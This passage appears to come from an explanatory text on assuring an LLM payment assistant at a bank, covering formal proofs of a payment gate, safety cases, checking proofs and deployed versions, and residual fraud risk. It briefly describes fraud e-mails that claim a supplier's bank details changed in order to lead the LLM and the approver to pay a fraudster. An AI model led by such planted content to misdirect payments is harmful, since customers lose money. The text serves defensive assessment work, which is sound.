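The operating records need protection from tampering too. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested storing records of its agents' actions where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The bank could store the gate's log the same way, so that neither a fraudster nor a manager hiding a mistake can delete a payment from it.

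Each row can fail without affecting the others. If the approvers have to confirm 900 payments a day, the proof about the gate still holds, but the top claim becomes doubtful. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas an outside supplier may change a language model without notice. Such a change would mean reassessing the rows about failure rates and approvers.

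For the last row, Lee and colleagues describe arguments that compare a system with what people used before. The bank could try to show that the assistant loses no more money to fraud than the clerks who used to prepare the payments. The bank then doesn't have to justify a limit from scratch, but it needs good records of the clerks' losses and has to assume those losses were acceptable.

AI developers are only beginning to write such cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so even a complete case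 would not show the bank how the model treats invoices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before each new stage. The reviewers it names are OpenAI's own safety group and a committee of its foundation's board, so this is still self-assessment.

The bank would like to build on its supplier's safety case, as an aircraft maker builds on evidence from the engine's maker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models. The gate's proof is especially useful here because it does not require a safety case for the model.

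### Evidence collected by people who want a yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because a team that has to show its system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. Leveson wanted analysts to try to show that a system is *unsafe*.

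Proofs are open to the same bias. A proof checker cannot accept a false step, but an engineer whose proof fails can add an assumption and get a valid proof. Assuming that "the amount is always positive" would be reasonable if the gate checked it, but would hide the credit-note fraud if it didn't. The assessor can therefore ask for the history of the property and its assumptions, including the failed attempts. If the bank added an assumption the day before submission, the assessor should find out which counterexample that assumption ruled out.

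Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, builds some of Leveson's remedy into the case. The team must also develop a negative view, which collects reasons the positive argument might be wrong, and record the doubts that remain. For the bank, one such reason is that the approver sees only the LLM's summary. The team either answers it with evidence, for instance from tests in which the approver sees the original invoice, or lists it as a residual risk.

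The quality of a negative view depends on who writes it. A team that writes both the case for the assistant and the case against it may choose objections it can easily answer. A bank could hire a separate team and pay it for each serious objection it finds, or have its fraud investigators write the case against the assistant before they see the case for it.

Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system, because developers are in a hurry and an AI can write a coherent document by itself. They propose that the person who makes the decision also state what they understand, backed by tests of their ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. At the bank, an assessor could ask the manager who signed the declaration what happens if the gate's clock jumps forward by 31 days. A manager who cannot say that another £500 becomes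 available from every account has not understood the limit. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone, so the tests' effect on decisions is unknown.

### Rewriting "no unauthorised payments"

Suppose the bank submits a proof with the headline "formally verified: no unauthorised payments". "Unauthorised" could mean that the customer did not want the payment, that the approver did not confirm it, or that it broke the bank's rules. The proof cannot establish the headline in the first sense, because the gate has no information about what the customer wanted. In the second sense the headline is false even in the model, because the gate may send up to £500 in 30 days without the approver. The proof supports only the third sense, and few customers would read the headline that way.

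The assessor asks the bank to replace the headline with the following statement.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the bank proved | In every run of the model: unapproved payments from an account total at most £500 in any 30 days; the gate pays a new account number only after the approver confirms that number and the amount; all payments from an account total at most £5,000 in any 24 hours |
| Version | Gate 4.2 with its settings of 1 December, and any LLM |
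| Assumptions | Money leaves only through the gate; confirmations come from the approver; the clock and the stored ledger are right; the running gate behaves like the model |
| What the proof leaves out | Whether the customer wanted the payment; whether someone deceived the approver |
| Residual risk | A 19–99% chance of at least one fraud a year, and a 0.12–84% chance that frauds take more than £10,000 |

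The risk figures use the ranges from the bank's tests of 100 attacks per safeguard. They assume 200 independent attack e-mails a year, each claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed. The fraudster's account number is new, so every payment to it goes to the approver. Each fraud can take at most £5,000, so losses can exceed £10,000 only if at least three succeed. The bank's best estimate is that each e-mail has a 0.6% chance of success, which gives a 12% chance of three or more successes in a year.

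The revised statement is less attractive than the headline, but each part of it can be checked or disputed.

### Rechecking the proof

*SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), counts a technique as formal if it yields something that a second, independent tool could check. An assessor can use the same test, which rules out a screenshot of the word "verified" but not a file of definitions, theorems and proofs.

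The assessor starts by running the proof on a clean computer with the tool versions the bank names. This can reveal missing files and unfinished steps. The proof assistant Lean, for example, lets an engineer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and only issues a warning. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem uses. The assessor should read that list, because an engineer could have added "the ledger is always correct" as an axiom and forgotten to mention it. The assessor also runs the proof through a separately written checker, to guard against mistakes in Lean's own.

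Some results come with a certificate that is much easier to check than to find. For the gate, the certificate is the stronger claim from the induction proof, *T* ≤ 500 and *S* = *T*. The engineer may have needed weeks to find it, but a second tool can quickly check it by repeating the induction.

A computed probability can have a certificate too. The bank submits the table of values V from its risk model, where V(s) is supposed to be the highest chance of reaching "paid" from state s. The assessor checks that no value is negative, that V(paid) is 1, and that for every other state s and every action a available there,

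**V(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)**

Any table that passes gives upper bounds on the true probabilities, even if the program that produced it was faulty. In the seven-state model, the value of 0.006 for "new e-mail" passes because neither of the fraudster's methods gives a higher value.

This check also catches the error from stopping value iteration too early. In the earlier example of endless e-mails that each succeed with probability 0.0001, the program wrongly returned 0.0001 as the total probability of success. Only a value of at least 1 passes the check. The assessor can reject 0.0001 with a pocket calculator, because it is less than 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.0001, which is about 0.0002.

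The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the documentation includes a proof, the bank should also archive the verifier and everything needed to run it, since a later version may not accept the old files.

### Is it the version that runs?

A valid proof about gate 4.2 is worth little if the bank runs gate 4.3. The assessor can check that the versions match by comparing the cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the file the proof covers with that of the file the bank runs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

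1. The proof file contains the fingerprint of the source code it concerns.
2. The assessor compiles that source code and compares the result with the program the bank released. This works only if the build is reproducible, so that the same source always gives exactly the same file.
3. Each server reports the fingerprint of the program it has loaded. A security chip in the server can sign the report, which makes it harder for a compromised server to lie.

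The settings need a fingerprint as well. If the £500 limit is in a separate file, someone can raise it to £5,000 without changing the program. Every server has to report its fingerprints, because if one of twelve still runs gate 4.1, about a twelfth of the payments go through unverified code. A single inspection shows only what ran that day. If the gate writes its fingerprint into the log with every payment, the assessor can pick fifty payments from the past year and check which version sent each one.

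Matching fingerprints do not show that the proof describes the code. If the bank built its gate like Cedar, the fingerprints would confirm that the servers run the tested Rust code, but only the tests would link that code to the proof. If the proof is about source code, the compiler is another link. The assessor should ask for evidence for each link and record which ones nobody has proved.

### When the code is secret

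If the bank had bought its gate from a software company, the company might refuse to hand over the source code. The AI Act gives supervisors a right to see it only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge conformity, and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential. A customer has no such right under the Act, so its access depends on the contract.

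An independent laboratory can check the proof and the build at the company's offices, then sign a report that includes the program's fingerprint. The bank compares that fingerprint with the one for the program on its own servers and never sees the code. But the bank has to trust the laboratory, which may hope for more work from the company that pays it. Cryptography could reduce the need for trust, since FlashProve already shows that a company can prove which model produced a reply. Checking an ordinary program's proof without revealing the program is possible in principle, but it would take far more computation than checking the proof openly.

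The assessor must be able to see the property, the definitions and the assumptions. If a supplier proves that "every payment is authorised" but withholds its definition of "authorised", the word might mean only that the gate sent the payment. Publishing the full text could help a fraudster by revealing, for example, that the gate holds payments above £500 and that nobody monitors the signing key. The bank could instead publish a summary and give the full text to its supervisor.

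Secrecy also affects the evidence that supports the unproved steps. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. If a threshold is defined by such numbers, the company itself decides whether its model has reached it.

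### Accept, limit or refuse

If the bank's proof passes the recheck and all twelve servers run gate 4.2, the assessor can accept the proof as evidence for the three rules, because the property is clear, the assumptions have owners and tests, and the proof does not depend on the LLM.

However, the submission fails the bank's own limit on residual risk, which is at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than £10,000 to fraud in a year. The whole range, from 0.12% to 84%, is above that limit. More tests might narrow the range, but they are unlikely to show that a system whose best estimate is 12% meets the limit.

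Refusing the assistant altogether would be reasonable if the bank had no way to reduce the risk. Here the assessor can limit it instead. The assistant may pay only account numbers that the customer has already registered personally, outside the assistant:

**G (sent → registered)**

Both of the fraudster's methods rely on a payment to his own account, so the gate now stops them even if the filter, the LLM and the approver all fail. The bank has to prove that the new version of the gate enforces the new rule, and show that the assistant cannot write to the register. It also has to update the risk model, because the best remaining attack is to persuade the customer to register the fraudster's account. The gate still does not stop fraud by registered suppliers, such as a builder who bills twice.

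The restriction makes the assistant less convenient because customers must enter each new supplier themselves. The bank could apply to lift the restriction once a year of records and larger tests support a lower estimate of risk. Until then, the assessor should specify in the decision the gate's version, the permitted use and the date of the next review, and state that permission lapses if money leaves by another route. The bank must drop the headline, but it may advertise the three rules and the restriction.
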